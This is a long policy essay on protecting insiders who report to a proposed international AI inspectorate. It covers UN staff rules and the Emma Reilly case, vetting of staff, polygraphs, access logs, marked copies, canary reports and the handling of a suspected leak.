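An inspectorate should adopt these rules, if only because they give an employee a respectable reason to say no, but they are weak protection on their own. The Charter sets no penalty for a government that pressures a UN official, and the official often does not want to report it. UNMOVIC's expert commissioners served as individuals, not as representatives of their states, yet some of them expressed national views and concerns. UNMOVIC considered this inevitable among UNSCOM's commissioners.

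The ban also leaves a gap, because a government that asks for information is not giving an instruction. A separate UN staff regulation covers such requests by barring staff from giving unpublished information to any government, except "in the normal course of their duties" or with the Secretary-General's authorisation. That exception may be necessary in an organisation whose staff talk to governments all day. But an official whose duties include answering delegations' questions can easily come to see a request for names as routine.

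### The activists' names that China asked for

In 2013 Emma Reilly, a British lawyer at the UN human rights office in Geneva, learned that colleagues were telling the Chinese delegation whether particular activists would attend the Human Rights Council, a body of governments that meets there. In her evidence to the British Parliament, *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People's Republic of China (PRC)*, Reilly called these disclosures dangerous "favours" to China and argued that they gave the authorities time to threaten activists or their families before the activists could speak.

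China was able to get information from the office by asking for it, without infiltrating it. Before a session in 2013, a Chinese government official emailed the office a list of names and asked which of these people would be there. UN Watch's *Whistleblower on trial*, an account by a campaign group that often criticises the UN, reports that Reilly's lawyer later cited an internal email, according to which the office had given names to the Chinese delegation that morning.

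The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1546* (2025) records that in February 2017 a news site published a confidential memo about Reilly's allegations. In a press release responding to the story, the UN human rights office did not deny confirming names, but said it confirmed attendance only once accreditation was formally under way, and only if it saw no obvious security risk. It later said it had stopped the practice in 2015. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Civil Society Statement* complains that UN officials contradicted one another about whether the practice continued.

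The UN could also argue that the Council's sessions and the names of those who attend are public. But an activist who testified in Reilly's case announced his appearances only afterwards, so that nobody could use his family to stop him. He said that the authorities had used his brother to put pressure on him before a session in 2012, and had barred the brother from leaving his city for several months in 2019. His evidence, which the UN did not seriously challenge, shows that advance notice was dangerous, but not that the UN's confirmation of a name led to any of these events.

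Reilly complained internally for years. A UN tribunal ruled in May 2019 that the UN had unlawfully failed to act on her complaint, according to South China Morning Post's *What to do when the UN human rights office may have violated*. In June 2020 the UN's head of management ordered her to stop discussing the matter with governments and the press. She continued, and the UN dismissed her in November 2021.

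The main ruling on her dismissal, the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), was partly in her favour. The judge found that the UN had never investigated the sharing of names, and that UN policy protected her letters warning the EU and several governments. But Reilly had also posted over 300 tweets and retweets, given at least ten unauthorised interviews and called for cuts to the UN's funding. The judge considered this serious misconduct and upheld the dismissal. The judge did not decide whether sharing the names had been lawful.

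A separate dispute concerned protection from retaliation. In July 2020 an independent reviewer found a preliminary case that the UN had retaliated against Reilly since 2013. The head of management rejected his recommendations on the grounds that he had gone beyond her complaint and had not asked the UN for its side. A lower tribunal found that UN policy did not say who, if anyone, could accept or reject such recommendations at that stage, but it let the decision stand as reasonable. The UN Appeals Tribunal dismissed her appeal in June 2025 (*Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*).

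The rulings mean that the UN could lawfully dismiss Reilly for her public campaign. The head of management who decided to dismiss her had earlier kept the sharing of names out of a 2019 inquiry, ordered her to be silent and rejected the reviewer's recommendations. The judge saw no conflict of interest in this, but an engineer who read the file would have little reason to believe that the organisation would protect her if one of its managers gave her name away.

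### Who may ask for a reporter's name

A triage unit should treat a request to confirm a name as a request for the name itself. In the Hall 4 example, an employer with twelve suspects could have its government ask about each in turn. If the inspectorate truthfully said no to eleven and declined to comment on the twelfth, it would have identified the engineer. The inspectorate should therefore give every government the same reply to every such question, through an office that does not know who made the report.

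The table sets out who could ask and what the others would get instead.

| Person or body | May ask for a name? | What they normally receive |
|---|---|---|
| Any government | No | The standard reply |
| Governing board | No | The case for an inspection, and yearly totals |
| Head of the inspectorate | No | The sanitised report and the readers' opinion |
| Case manager | Yes, in writing | The sanitised report |
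| Financial auditors | No | Costs by case number |
| Security auditor | No | Access logs |
| Review panel | Only to settle a complaint | The case file, if the complaint requires it |

The manager would need a reason from a short published list, such as an immediate danger to the reporter or her request for help with asylum. The custodian and the second approver outside the unit should each be able to refuse. Only the review panel, perhaps three retired judges from states without major laboratories, could overrule them, and only on the listed grounds. Its decisions would have to be binding. According to a United Nations (2025) summary of another ruling against Reilly, staff cannot appeal against the UN Ethics Office's recommendations, which leaves them with little recourse if the advice is bad.

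Staff should record every request on the day they receive it, including a casual question at an embassy reception. The entry should give the name of the person who asked, the exact question and the reply. Since the list of people a government asked about is sensitive, only the security auditor and the panel should see it. The inspectorate could still publish how many requests each government made. These counts would reveal nothing about reporters, because all requests get the same reply. Publishing them could also discourage requests, since most governments would not want to be shown making the most.

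The most debatable of these rules is keeping the head of the inspectorate outside the compartment. She has to defend inspections to hostile governments, and may not want to risk her reputation on evidence she hasn't read. Blix reserved the right to see all the intelligence UNMOVIC received, but his sources were governments, which could protect themselves, and he needed their material to choose sites. A head who doubts a sanitised report can have two other readers check the original.

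The head of the inspectorate is the person governments can pressure most easily. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, before his term ended. An international tribunal ruled the next year that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the job. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could recall the head of an AI inspectorate in the same way. If she does not know the names of any insiders who report to the inspectorate, she cannot reveal them to keep her job, and she can truthfully tell an ambassador that she does not know them.

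The unit should still report its conclusions to her, since somebody has to decide whether to propose an inspection. The panel should appoint and remove the custodian and the readers, and hear complaints that the unit has suppressed a case. Governments would presumably choose the panel's members, so they could still influence the unit, though less directly. Long single terms for panel members would help, as they do for readers.

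The governing board consists of the states that insiders may report on, so it should see neither raw reports nor totals by country. If the board learned of even one report about China that year, Chinese laboratories would know to look for the source. Any exception to the draft treaty's duty to share information would have to cover both kinds of information. The agreement should also bar national courts from ordering the inspectorate to hand over its files, as a 1946 convention does for the UN's archives.

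External audits are an easily overlooked way for a government to learn an insider's identity. The UN's external auditors are the heads of three member states' national audit offices, and they can ask for receipts. If the inspectorate had similar auditors and paid to move an engineer's family abroad, the auditors could see the family's names on the airline invoice. To prevent this, the custodian could make such payments from a separate fund and give the auditors only amounts and case numbers. A member of the review panel would check a sample of these against the original receipts.

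## Vetting staff when the vetting state may be the adversary

Long contracts and a ban on government instructions can protect an honest reader, but they do nothing about an applicant who already works for a government. Employers with secrets to keep try to catch such people through vetting. National agencies do this by searching police records and intelligence files, which an international inspectorate would not have. It could ask the applicant's own government to search its records, but that government may have sent her.

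### What vetting looks for

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) lists the usual grounds for doubt, including contact with hostile intelligence services, lies on the security form, criminal convictions, alcohol abuse, serious debt and unexplained wealth. For the highest clearance, investigators look at the last ten years of a person's life, or the last seven if they also interview her and people who know her.

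An inspectorate could do much of this vetting itself, because applicants will usually agree to hand over their records to get the job.

| Subject | What the inspectorate can do | What it needs a government for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Contact schools and people who knew her as a child | Confirming that a birth certificate is genuine |
| Employment | Call former managers and co-authors | Learning about secret government work |
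| Finances | Ask for tax returns, bank statements and a credit report | Finding accounts she has not declared |
| Contacts | Ask about travel and officials she knows | Searching for meetings with known intelligence officers |
| Family exposure | Ask where her relatives live and who employs them | Learning whether anyone has already threatened them |
| Conduct | Search court records and public posts, and interview colleagues | Obtaining full police records |

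Interviews with childhood friends might have helped expose the Russian officer who posed as a Brazilian to get an internship at the International Criminal Court. But most of the checks in the middle column rely on the applicant's honesty, so they are better at finding people a government could pressure later than at finding people it has already recruited, who have every reason to lie.

### Clearance from the home state

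NATO leaves vetting to its members, each of which investigates its own nationals and decides whether to grant, refuse or withdraw their clearances. If a NATO office has doubts about an employee, it must report them to the national authority that granted the clearance. A triage unit that followed this rule might tell a government that its own agent was under suspicion, then have to wait for that government to decide whether the agent kept his clearance.

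The European Commission's *Personnel Security* rules are similar. The Commission sends an employee's questionnaire to the security authority of his home state. He normally cannot see information classified as confidential or above until that authority assures the Commission that it knows nothing against him. National experts on secondment bring a clearance from their own government. If the EU counterintelligence post held by E., the seconded Hungarian officer, required a clearance, Hungary would have issued it to its own spy.

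A government can also remove someone under these rules by doing nothing. When an authorisation is due for renewal, the Commission can extend it for up to 12 months while it waits for the home authority's opinion. If none arrives, the employee must move to work that needs no clearance. A triage unit with this rule could lose its most persistent reader because her home authority did not reply.

Home-state vetting suits NATO fairly well because its members mostly fear the same outsiders, but it still failed badly in Estonia. Herman Simm, who headed the country's National Security Authority, spied for Russia from 1995 until his arrest in 2008, according to *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009). The Estonian-Canadian news site eesti.ca reports that his duties included handling security clearances for military and intelligence personnel, and that Russia also wanted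 him to spot potential recruits. Clearance files are useful for this because they can record a person's debts, drinking and family troubles.

Simm owned about half a dozen properties and a collection of expensive paintings. Unexplained wealth is a standard reason for suspicion, but the Estonian authorities did not ask about Simm's until late. Their prosecutor said that he had passed on at least a few hundred classified documents. A secret NATO assessment put the number in the thousands, according to Spiegel's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy "Most Damaging in Alliance History"* (2010).

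When an inspectorate asks a government to clear one of its citizens, the government also learns that this person is about to handle secrets. The inspectorate could hide its readers by requesting the same check for everyone it hires. If it hired 300 people, five of them readers, a government that received the requests would not know which few to approach.

When work requires a native speaker, NATO in exceptional cases lets an interpreter without the right clearance see specific documents, up to the highest classification. A triage unit should avoid such exceptions by vetting several interpreters before it needs them.

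### American loyalty checks at the UN

In 1949 the United States began commenting on some of its citizens at the UN under a secret arrangement with Secretary-General Trygve Lie, which the State Department described in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Matthews, 1953). Because the evidence was classified, the department gave Lie only the briefest summaries. In 1952 a grand jury and a Senate subcommittee questioned American UN employees about communism. The grand jury indicted nobody, but some employees refused to answer, and Lie dismissed a number of them. In 1953 the United States began investigating the loyalty of all its citizens at the UN.

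In January 1953 President Truman ordered checks on every American whom the UN employed or was considering. The test was whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government (National Archives, *Executive Order 10422*, 1953). That month Lodge, the new American ambassador to the UN, counted about 2,000 people to investigate there and 1,500 in other international bodies (*The United States Representative at the United Nations (Lodge) to the President*, 1953). He asked Eisenhower to support a request for $1 million to start the work, about $290 a person.

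The results were formally only advice, and the Secretary-General still decided whom to employ. But Matthews expected that if the UN's General Assembly blocked the plan, Congress would withhold funds or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. He thought most governments would back the plan only if they believed it was necessary to keep American support. Members of several delegations said privately that the plan would leave UN staff too dependent on their own governments.

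An American under suspicion could have a hearing before a loyalty board, bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, but an applicant might never get a hearing. Franklin, in *Memorandum for the Files*, describes a meeting in August 1953 at which the board agreed to report damaging findings about applicants before an investigation was complete. A State Department official had explained that the Secretary-General might then choose somebody else.

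The programme found very few people with links to communist groups, according to the National Archives' *Classification 138*. The International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) would not let the FBI interview their staff or see their files. In 1975 the FBI said that the main problem at the UN was Russians, whom the programme did not cover. The programme may have deterred some American agents from applying, but it also deterred other people. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* that the order behind the programme was unlawful as applied to David Ozonoff, a doctor seeking work at WHO. Breyer (1984) reasoned that the order's vague terms, such as "advocacy of revolution", would discourage applicants from lawful political speech. The government had investigated Ozonoff in 1970 and cleared him.

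The programme also tested for loyalty to the United States, which is the wrong loyalty for an inspectorate to test. An American who reads reports for the inspectorate is doing her job when she refuses to tell Washington who sent one, but a US loyalty check could count that refusal against her. According to Time magazine, a UN advisory board took the opposite position, saying that employees who found it hard to put the UN above their own government should quit.

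### How much one check can achieve

Suppose 1,000 people apply for sensitive posts and 2% of them, or 20, are agents. Vetting flags half of the agents and 5% of everyone else. That is 10 agents and 49 honest people, so only about 17% of those flagged are agents. Of the 941 who pass, 10 are agents, or about 1.1%. For a unit of five readers, vetting roughly halves the chance of employing at least one agent, from about 10% to about 5%.

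The result depends on who does the checking. The table assumes that a home state never flags its own agents and that checks by different investigators are independent.

| Check | Agents flagged, out of 20 | Honest people flagged, out of 980 | Agents among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| One honest check | 10 | 49 | 1.1% |
| Home state, which sent half of the agents | 5 | 49 | 1.6% |
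| Home state, which sent all of the agents | 0 | 49 | 2.1% |
| Two honest checks, either of which can exclude | 15 | 96 | 0.6% |

If the home state sent all the agents, its vetting slightly raises their share of the candidates, because it removes only honest people. The inspectorate might also relax its other precautions because everyone on its staff has passed.

A second honestly conducted check halves the remaining risk but nearly doubles the number of honest people excluded. Real checks are less independent than these figures assume, because two investigators who call the same former employer will hear the same story. None of these rates comes from data, because nobody can count the agents a check misses.

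### The polygraph

Some governments add a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The best-known review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), was prompted by the US Department of Energy's testing of staff at its nuclear laboratories. It calculates what would happen if 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, took a test more accurate than the evidence supports.

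| Setting | Result | Spies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the first setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. At the second, eight of the ten spies pass. The cause is the low base rate, the small share of spies among those tested. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

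Applicants to a triage unit might include a larger share of spies. If 2% of 1,000 applicants were spies, the first setting would catch 16 of the 20 spies and wrongly fail about 157 of the 980 honest people. Only about 0.5% of those who passed would be spies. In theory, this is better than the background check in the earlier example.

Polygraph screening has problems beyond the base rate. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, about which an examiner can ask much clearer questions than "Have you ever worked for a foreign government?" People can also learn to alter their responses, and agents of a major intelligence service are the most likely to have been taught how. Ana Montes, the Pentagon analyst who spied for Cuba, passed a polygraph in 1994. Truthful people who think the examiner suspects them may react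 as liars do, which could count against an American or Chinese applicant who believes she is already under suspicion because of her nationality.

The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer polygraph research in 2019 and found that its quality had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. The Department of Energy cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

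The National Research Council did think polygraphs could deter some spies and prompt others to confess, because people believe the tests work. An inspectorate could probably get some of this benefit from a long interview with an experienced investigator, and it would not have to decide which country's polygraph examiners to trust.

### Who else could do the checking

An inspectorate has several alternatives to relying on the home state, and each gives somebody else power over its staff.

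| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Has an intelligence service and a reason to keep spies out | Knows little about people who have never lived there |
| Several states | Rivals look for each other's agents | More governments learn the names, and each can smear a candidate |
| The inspectorate's investigators | No government has to learn who applied | Cannot search police or intelligence files |
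| Independent panel | Can weigh evidence from all sides | Cannot test a claim that a state will not explain |

The host state is the most useful government for vetting if it has no major laboratory and little stake in the agreement. When a NATO employee's clearance is up for renewal, the host country searches its own records if the employee's home authority asks, but the home authority still decides. An inspectorate could reverse this by having the host search first and treating the home state's reply as one piece of evidence.

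Having several states vet each applicant makes it harder for one government to place an agent, because an American service might recognise a Chinese agent whom China had certified. But if each of ten states could exclude anyone it flagged, and each independently flagged 5% of honest applicants, about 40% of honest applicants would fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A government could also deliberately flag an honest applicant, such as the only specialist from a neutral country.

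A panel would reduce this danger by judging the evidence itself, without taking a government's word for it or seeing its files. The panel would give no weight to a state's statement that it had "concerns" about an applicant if the state said nothing more, as the United States did in its summaries for the UN. If the state produced a record of a bank transfer or a photograph of a meeting, the panel could ask the applicant to explain it.

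Some true warnings would fail this test because an intelligence service often cannot prove what it knows without revealing how it found out. The panel could pass these warnings to the inspectorate's own investigators as leads. A similar warning reportedly alerted Twitter to its Saudi informant.

The most workable combination is probably to have the inspectorate's investigators check every applicant, ask the host state to search its records, and let any other government submit evidence to the panel. The inspectorate would need a dedicated investigative staff, perhaps former detectives and forensic accountants from several countries. Their files would be nearly as dangerous as the insider reports because they would list every reader's weaknesses. The unit should store them separately, open each one only for a named task, and destroy what it no longer needs when a reader leaves.

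### Vetoes and appeals

No government should be able to veto a reader by withholding a clearance. Only the panel should be able to reject a candidate on security grounds, and only by majority vote. A home state's silence should never count as a refusal.

This would give applicants more protection than the EU's rules do. A Commission employee whose home authority will not vouch for him can ask for a hearing. The Commission may then ask the authority to clarify its findings, as far as national law allows, but if the authority confirms them, he is denied access. He can challenge the Commission's decision under the EU's staff rules, but the investigation behind it falls under his home state's law. A reader who has offended her government may get little help from an appeal in its courts.

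A refused applicant should receive written reasons, in as much detail as possible. Some evidence will have to stay secret to protect its source. In certain security cases in Britain and Canada, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see and challenge such evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person it concerns. The panel could also appoint a special advocate, and disregard any evidence that neither the applicant nor her advocate had a chance to answer.

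Three judges who took no part in the first decision could hear the appeal. The inspectorate would need to create this body, because the tribunal that hears staff complaints against the IAEA and the OPCW does not normally accept cases from outside applicants.

The governing board should also have no power to override the outcome of an appeal. By July 1953, 20 of the Americans the UN had dismissed were appealing to its staff tribunal, according to *Appeals By American Employees*. Eleven won awards totaling nearly £64,000, but the United States argued that the General Assembly could refuse to pay, as *Dismissals by UN* (Press, 1954) reported. The International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to three that the Assembly could not refuse.

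The United States accepted the ruling but joined Argentina in proposing to let a majority of the Assembly send any of the tribunal's judgments to a new review board. The UN General Assembly's *Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) records that some delegates objected that the Assembly, as a political body, was poorly suited to choosing which cases to review. A government that had lost a case against a reader at an AI inspectorate would have even more reason to want that power.

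The unit can allow appeals and still be cautious. If 40 people apply for five posts, vetting will wrongly flag about two of them at the rates in the earlier example. The unit can do without two good applicants, so the panel can refuse someone on fairly weak evidence. It should require much stronger evidence to dismiss a reader who already has the job, partly because a hostile government could use a false accusation to get rid of her. The unit should tell nobody else why it refused or dismissed someone, since a rumour that she failed a security check could end her career.

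### Repeat checks and threatened relatives

A check at hiring cannot catch someone a government recruits three years later. NATO clearances last up to ten years, or seven at the highest level, and the Commission normally reviews its authorisations every five years. Under NATO's rule, a reader could complete a single seven-year term without a second check.

Frequent full checks would also produce false alarms. If the unit repeated the check every year and it wrongly flagged 5% of honest readers, an honest reader would have a 26% chance of being flagged at least once over the six repeats in a seven-year term (1 − 0.95⁶). With five readers, the unit should expect one or two false alarms per term. A flag should therefore start an inquiry, during which the reader stays on full pay but takes no new cases.

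A short yearly review and one full check about halfway through the term would be a reasonable compromise. In the yearly review, the reader would update her account of her finances, travel, relationships and relatives. NATO also expects people with clearances, especially those in sensitive posts, to report changes in their personal circumstances as they happen. Such reports matter more than the date of the next check if a reader's brother has just moved to Beijing or lost his job in a ministry. Monitoring how readers use the files would have to catch most of what the checks and reports miss.

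Having relatives in a powerful state should not automatically exclude someone. NATO's directive allows a clearance for a person whose close family might come under pressure, as long as her loyalty and reliability are otherwise beyond dispute. That is sensible for most jobs at an inspectorate, since a strict rule would exclude many Chinese-speaking engineers. The unit can be choosier about its five readers. If two applicants are equally good, it should prefer the one whose parents live somewhere safe, because a threat to parents can coerce even a perfectly loyal person.

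The inspectorate should decide in advance what it will do when a reader reports a threat. Suspending her access the same day would let her tell whoever is threatening her that she can no longer see anything. The inspectorate could then move her to other work at the same pay and grade, and put her in touch with an adviser outside her chain of command. Rules like NATO's would require it to inform her home state, but it should not do so if that state may be behind the threat.

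A reader's relatives may need to leave their country quickly. The host state and a few others could agree beforehand to issue visas within days, and the draft treaty's offer of asylum to reporters could extend to the families of staff. Some relatives will be unable or unwilling to leave. Moving a family also attracts attention, and if the inspectorate moved only readers' families, the government there could work out who the readers were. The inspectorate should offer the same help to all staff, even though this costs more.

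## Detecting a leak and limiting the damage

Vetting cannot catch everyone, so the unit also needs ways to detect leaks. Most of the usual methods work less well here than in a bank or a ministry, because the unit has few staff, receives few reports, and may never learn what happened to the people who wrote them.

### Logs and alerts

US agencies have had to monitor what staff do on classified networks since a presidential order in 2011, which followed Chelsea Manning's disclosure of hundreds of thousands of files to WikiLeaks. Standards issued in 2012 require agencies to combine access logs with personnel and security files, since a large download is more worrying from someone with unexplained debts.

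Logs can quickly identify a leaker who leaves a trace. In 2017 the National Security Agency found that six people had printed a classified report that had reached a news website. Only one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer, and she went to prison. But logs are useless if nobody reads them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, repeatedly searched the bureau's case system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system recorded his searches, but the FBI rarely checked such records.

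A compromised reader in a triage unit could open the reports assigned to her, handle them properly and describe them to an intelligence officer that evening. Her log would look like an honest colleague's because she would not need to search for anything. Alerts on unusual searches mainly catch people who browse or copy in bulk, and compartments and export controls should already prevent both.

The alerts are less reliable when there are few readers. Suppose honest readers each reopen an average of four old files a month, and the software raises an alert when someone reopens nine or more. If the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, five honest readers would cause about 1.3 alerts a year. If one of the five were a spy who averaged two extra files a month, the total would rise to about 2.9. An auditor could easily confuse a year with a spy and a year without one. A bank can compare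 a clerk with hundreds of others who do the same job, but the only neutral reader who knows Chinese has no such peers and will always look unusual.

Logs become more useful once the unit knows which reporters have come to harm. If software assigns two of the five readers to each report at random, and one reader betrays three reporters, the log for the first case leaves two suspects. By the third case, the chance that an innocent colleague was also on all three is only 6% (4 × 0.25³). With permanent pairs, the unit could never use the log to tell the spy from her partner. This reasoning fails if the laboratory identified one of the three reporters without the spy's help, and it works only after three reporters have been harmed.

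### Logs as a map to reporters

A detailed log can expose a reporter even if it contains none of her words. It might show that a message arrived at 23:40 on 3 June, that a Chinese interpreter joined the case the next morning, and that the custodian unlocked a name on the 9th. Anyone who stole the log would learn that an insider at a Chinese laboratory had written in and probably needed help. In the Hall 4 example, if nine of the twelve people who knew about the run were on shift when the message arrived and could not have sent it from work, the employer would have only three suspects.

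The unit can remove much of this detail. Case codes should be random, with no date or country in them, and the system should record only the week in which a message arrived. The security auditor could see a number in place of each staff member's name. A member of the review panel would hold the list that matches numbers to names, and would use it only when an alert justified doing so. Otherwise a government could learn more by recruiting the auditor than by recruiting a reader.

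Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. A leak can take more than ten years to surface, as the IAEA leak in Tehran did, and an inspectorate that had deleted its logs after a year would have no records from which to start an investigation. A reasonable compromise is to delete exact times after a few months but keep, for 20 years, a record of which staff member opened which case code on which day.

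### Individually marked copies

If everyone receives a slightly different version of a document, a leaked copy can show whose it was. Choosing between two phrases in each of five places gives 32 versions (2⁵), enough for everyone likely to see a sanitised report. The unit should not reword raw reports, because a changed word could change the accusation, but it can vary the spacing and layout on each reader's screen.

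The inspectorate can use the marks only if it obtains the leaked copy, and an intelligence service will rarely publish one. The marks disappear if the leaker retells the report from memory or has an AI model paraphrase it. Someone who obtains two versions can compare them to find the differences. Marks also identify only the copy that leaked, so if a spy photographs a colleague's screen, the marks will lead investigators to the colleague.

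Marked copies are probably most useful for sanitised reports and inspection plans, which more people see and governments are more likely to quote. They do little to protect raw reports.

### Colleagues and leavers

In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their employers' computers. About 80% of the insiders had behaved in a worrying way at work beforehand. But most were angry employees or former employees, and a trained agent would take care to avoid such behavior.

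Colleagues sometimes notice spies. A co-worker at the Defense Intelligence Agency reported a suspicion about Ana Montes in 1996. An investigator interviewed her but found too little evidence to pursue the case, and she spied for Cuba for another five years. The European Commission gave little weight to its staff's warning about the Hungarian officer E. Both warnings were right, so the weak point was the response. A 2020 guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends a standing team of security, personnel and legal staff to assess such concerns. For a unit of five, the team would have to come from outside the unit. It should record even concerns that lead to no action, because a second concern about the same person from a different colleague is much stronger evidence than the first.

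People tend to raise concerns about colleagues who seem foreign or awkward, so the team should ask what the colleague did and give little weight to a general feeling about that person.

Exit interviews cost little but catch few spies, because someone who has lied for years can also lie in an interview. They work better with honest leavers, who may describe a colleague's odd questions once they no longer have to share an office. The weeks before the interview deserve more attention, since Carnegie Mellon's researchers found that many employees who stole intellectual property did so within about a month of leaving. A departing reader should therefore stop receiving new cases some weeks before her last day.

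### Canary reports

To use canary reports, the unit's overseers would mix invented reports in with the real ones. If a laboratory accused in an invented report starts questioning staff about the events it describes, somebody has leaked the report.

Coleen Rooney, the wife of an English footballer, used this method in 2019 to find out who was passing her private Instagram posts to *The Sun*. She hid her posts from every account but one, posted invented stories, and waited for them to appear in the newspaper. The High Court later found that her accusation against the account's owner was substantially true. The method would be harder for an inspectorate to use against an intelligence service, because intelligence services mostly keep what they learn secret.

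Suppose a compromised reader passes on 30% of the reports she sees, and a leaked canary causes a visible reaction 20% of the time. Each canary then has a 6% chance of exposing the leak (0.30 × 0.20), and twelve together have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.94¹²). Laboratories also question staff and move equipment for unrelated reasons, so the last column of the table assumes that each canary has a 2% chance of coinciding with something that looks like a reaction.

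| Canaries a reader sees | Chance of exposing her if she leaks | Chance of a false alarm if she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 8% |
| 12 | 52% | 22% |
| 24 | 77% | 38% |
| 38 | 90% | 54% |

An apparent reaction to a canary is weak evidence that a reader is a spy. If 2% of readers are spies, a reader with at least one apparent reaction to her twelve canaries has only about a 6% chance of being one. Two or more reactions raise the chance to about 18%. Seeing no reaction is only somewhat reassuring, since it lowers the chance from 2% to about 1%.

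The calculation also assumes that the compromised reader sees all twelve canaries. If software sends each one to two of five readers at random, she will see about five, and the chance of exposing her falls to about 25%. When a canary leaks, the other reader who received it comes under the same suspicion. To give every reader about twelve canaries, the unit would need 30, and if it receives only 60 real reports a year, a third of its files would be fake. Readers would spend much of their time assessing fake reports and might start treating real ones as tests.

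A wrong suspicion can last for years. Before the FBI identified Hanssen, it was convinced that the spy was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer. It sent a man with a foreign accent to Kelley's door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit the next day, as an innocent person would, but the FBI kept suspecting him until it obtained a file from a Russian source.

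### The danger of accusing a real laboratory

A convincing canary has to accuse a real laboratory, and it is designed to make that laboratory hunt for the person who wrote it. If the canary leaks, the laboratory will look for an employee who could have known the invented facts, and may find one. She could lose her job or go to prison for something she didn't do. The inspectorate would have caused this harm to test its own staff, without asking her.

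If a government discovered that the inspectorate had written false accusations against the country's laboratories, it could dismiss every later report as another invention. An invented report could also turn out to be true, in which case the unit would have warned a real violator.

Some kinds of canary avoid most of this:

- The custodian can receive an invented name and phone number with no accusation attached, since she never sees the text of a report. Any call to that number means that the name has leaked.
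- An attached file can contain a link to a web page that the inspectorate controls. Readers work on computers with no outside connection, so a visit to the page means that a copy has left the room. The link won't catch someone who leaks from memory or opens the file offline.
- A report can point to something anyone might have seen, such as building work visible from a public road, so that no employee comes under suspicion.

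The first two also produce far fewer false alarms than watching a laboratory's staff for signs of nervousness. A rival's recruiter might also call an invented phone number, and would have no reason to alert the laboratory.

The agreement should say that the inspectorate tests its staff with fictitious reports, known as canaries. This would deter some leaks and give governments less cause to feel cheated. Before planting a canary, the inspectorate could deposit a sealed copy with the review panel, so that it could later prove it had never treated the accusation as real. Two people outside the unit should be able to stop a canary before it reaches an analyst or leads to an inspection. Canaries that imply a particular insider at a real laboratory are hard to justify as routine tests. They might be defensible if other evidence already pointed to a leak and the invented insider resembled nobody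 who worked there.

### The first weeks after a suspected leak

The unit should preserve the evidence first, because logs get overwritten and people delete messages. Within hours, two people from outside the unit should copy the access logs, door records and relevant disks and deposit the copies with the review panel. They can take most of this from routine backups without touching the suspect's computer.

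The next step is to cut off the suspect's access without letting her notice, so that she does not flee as Twitter's Ali Alzabarah did. This would be difficult under the rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose director-general must immediately notify any staff member involved, in writing, once he decides to investigate. If he restricts a suspect's duties or access, a registered letter should explain why and how to challenge the restriction. A triage unit should keep these rules in most cases because they protect staff from secret investigations, but it could let a judge on the review panel delay written notice for up to 30 days. During the delay, the software would assign the suspect only practice cases, which readers already receive in quiet weeks.

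The unit should warn the reporter at this stage, before the inquiry has proved anything. She may need days to get her family out, and proof may take months. The custodian can send the warning through the reporting system, but a message that appears on a phone at work could expose her, so the form should ask every reporter at the start how the unit can reach her safely. The unit cannot warn an anonymous reporter who never logs in again. The warning should say what may have leaked and what help is available, and let the reporter decide what to do. If she flees, the laboratory will notice and the suspect may learn that the unit is looking for a leak, but her safety should still come before the investigation.

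The unit then has to review every report the suspect saw. At 80 a year, a reader who has served three years will have seen about 240. Reviewing ten a day would take nearly five weeks, so reviewers should begin with reports from people who still work at the laboratory. The suspect's partner on each case is best placed to assess what may have leaked, because she has already read the report and nobody else has to see it. But the suspect may also have helped to suppress true reports, so a new reader, not the partner who agreed to close them, should reread the closed cases. If the unit closes 60% of cases, that means rereading about 144 of the 240.

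Deciding whom to tell is the most political step. The OPCW's confidentiality policy requires it to investigate any breach that a member state alleges and to make the full report available to that state. Any state that asks can have a version without the confidential details. If a triage unit followed the same rule, a state that insiders had reported could allege a leak just to get the findings. The unit should tell the review panel on the first day, and the host state's security service when it needs that service's help. It should tell the governing board only after trying to warn the reporters, and it should send every member the same brief notice at the same time. The notice should not indicate which countries the reports concerned.

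The unit should also tell the public about a leak, perhaps within six months. The news will discourage some insiders from reporting, at least for a while. But an engineer who decides to report has a right to know that the unit has failed before, and if she first learns of it from a newspaper, she will have less reason to believe that the unit has fixed the problem.

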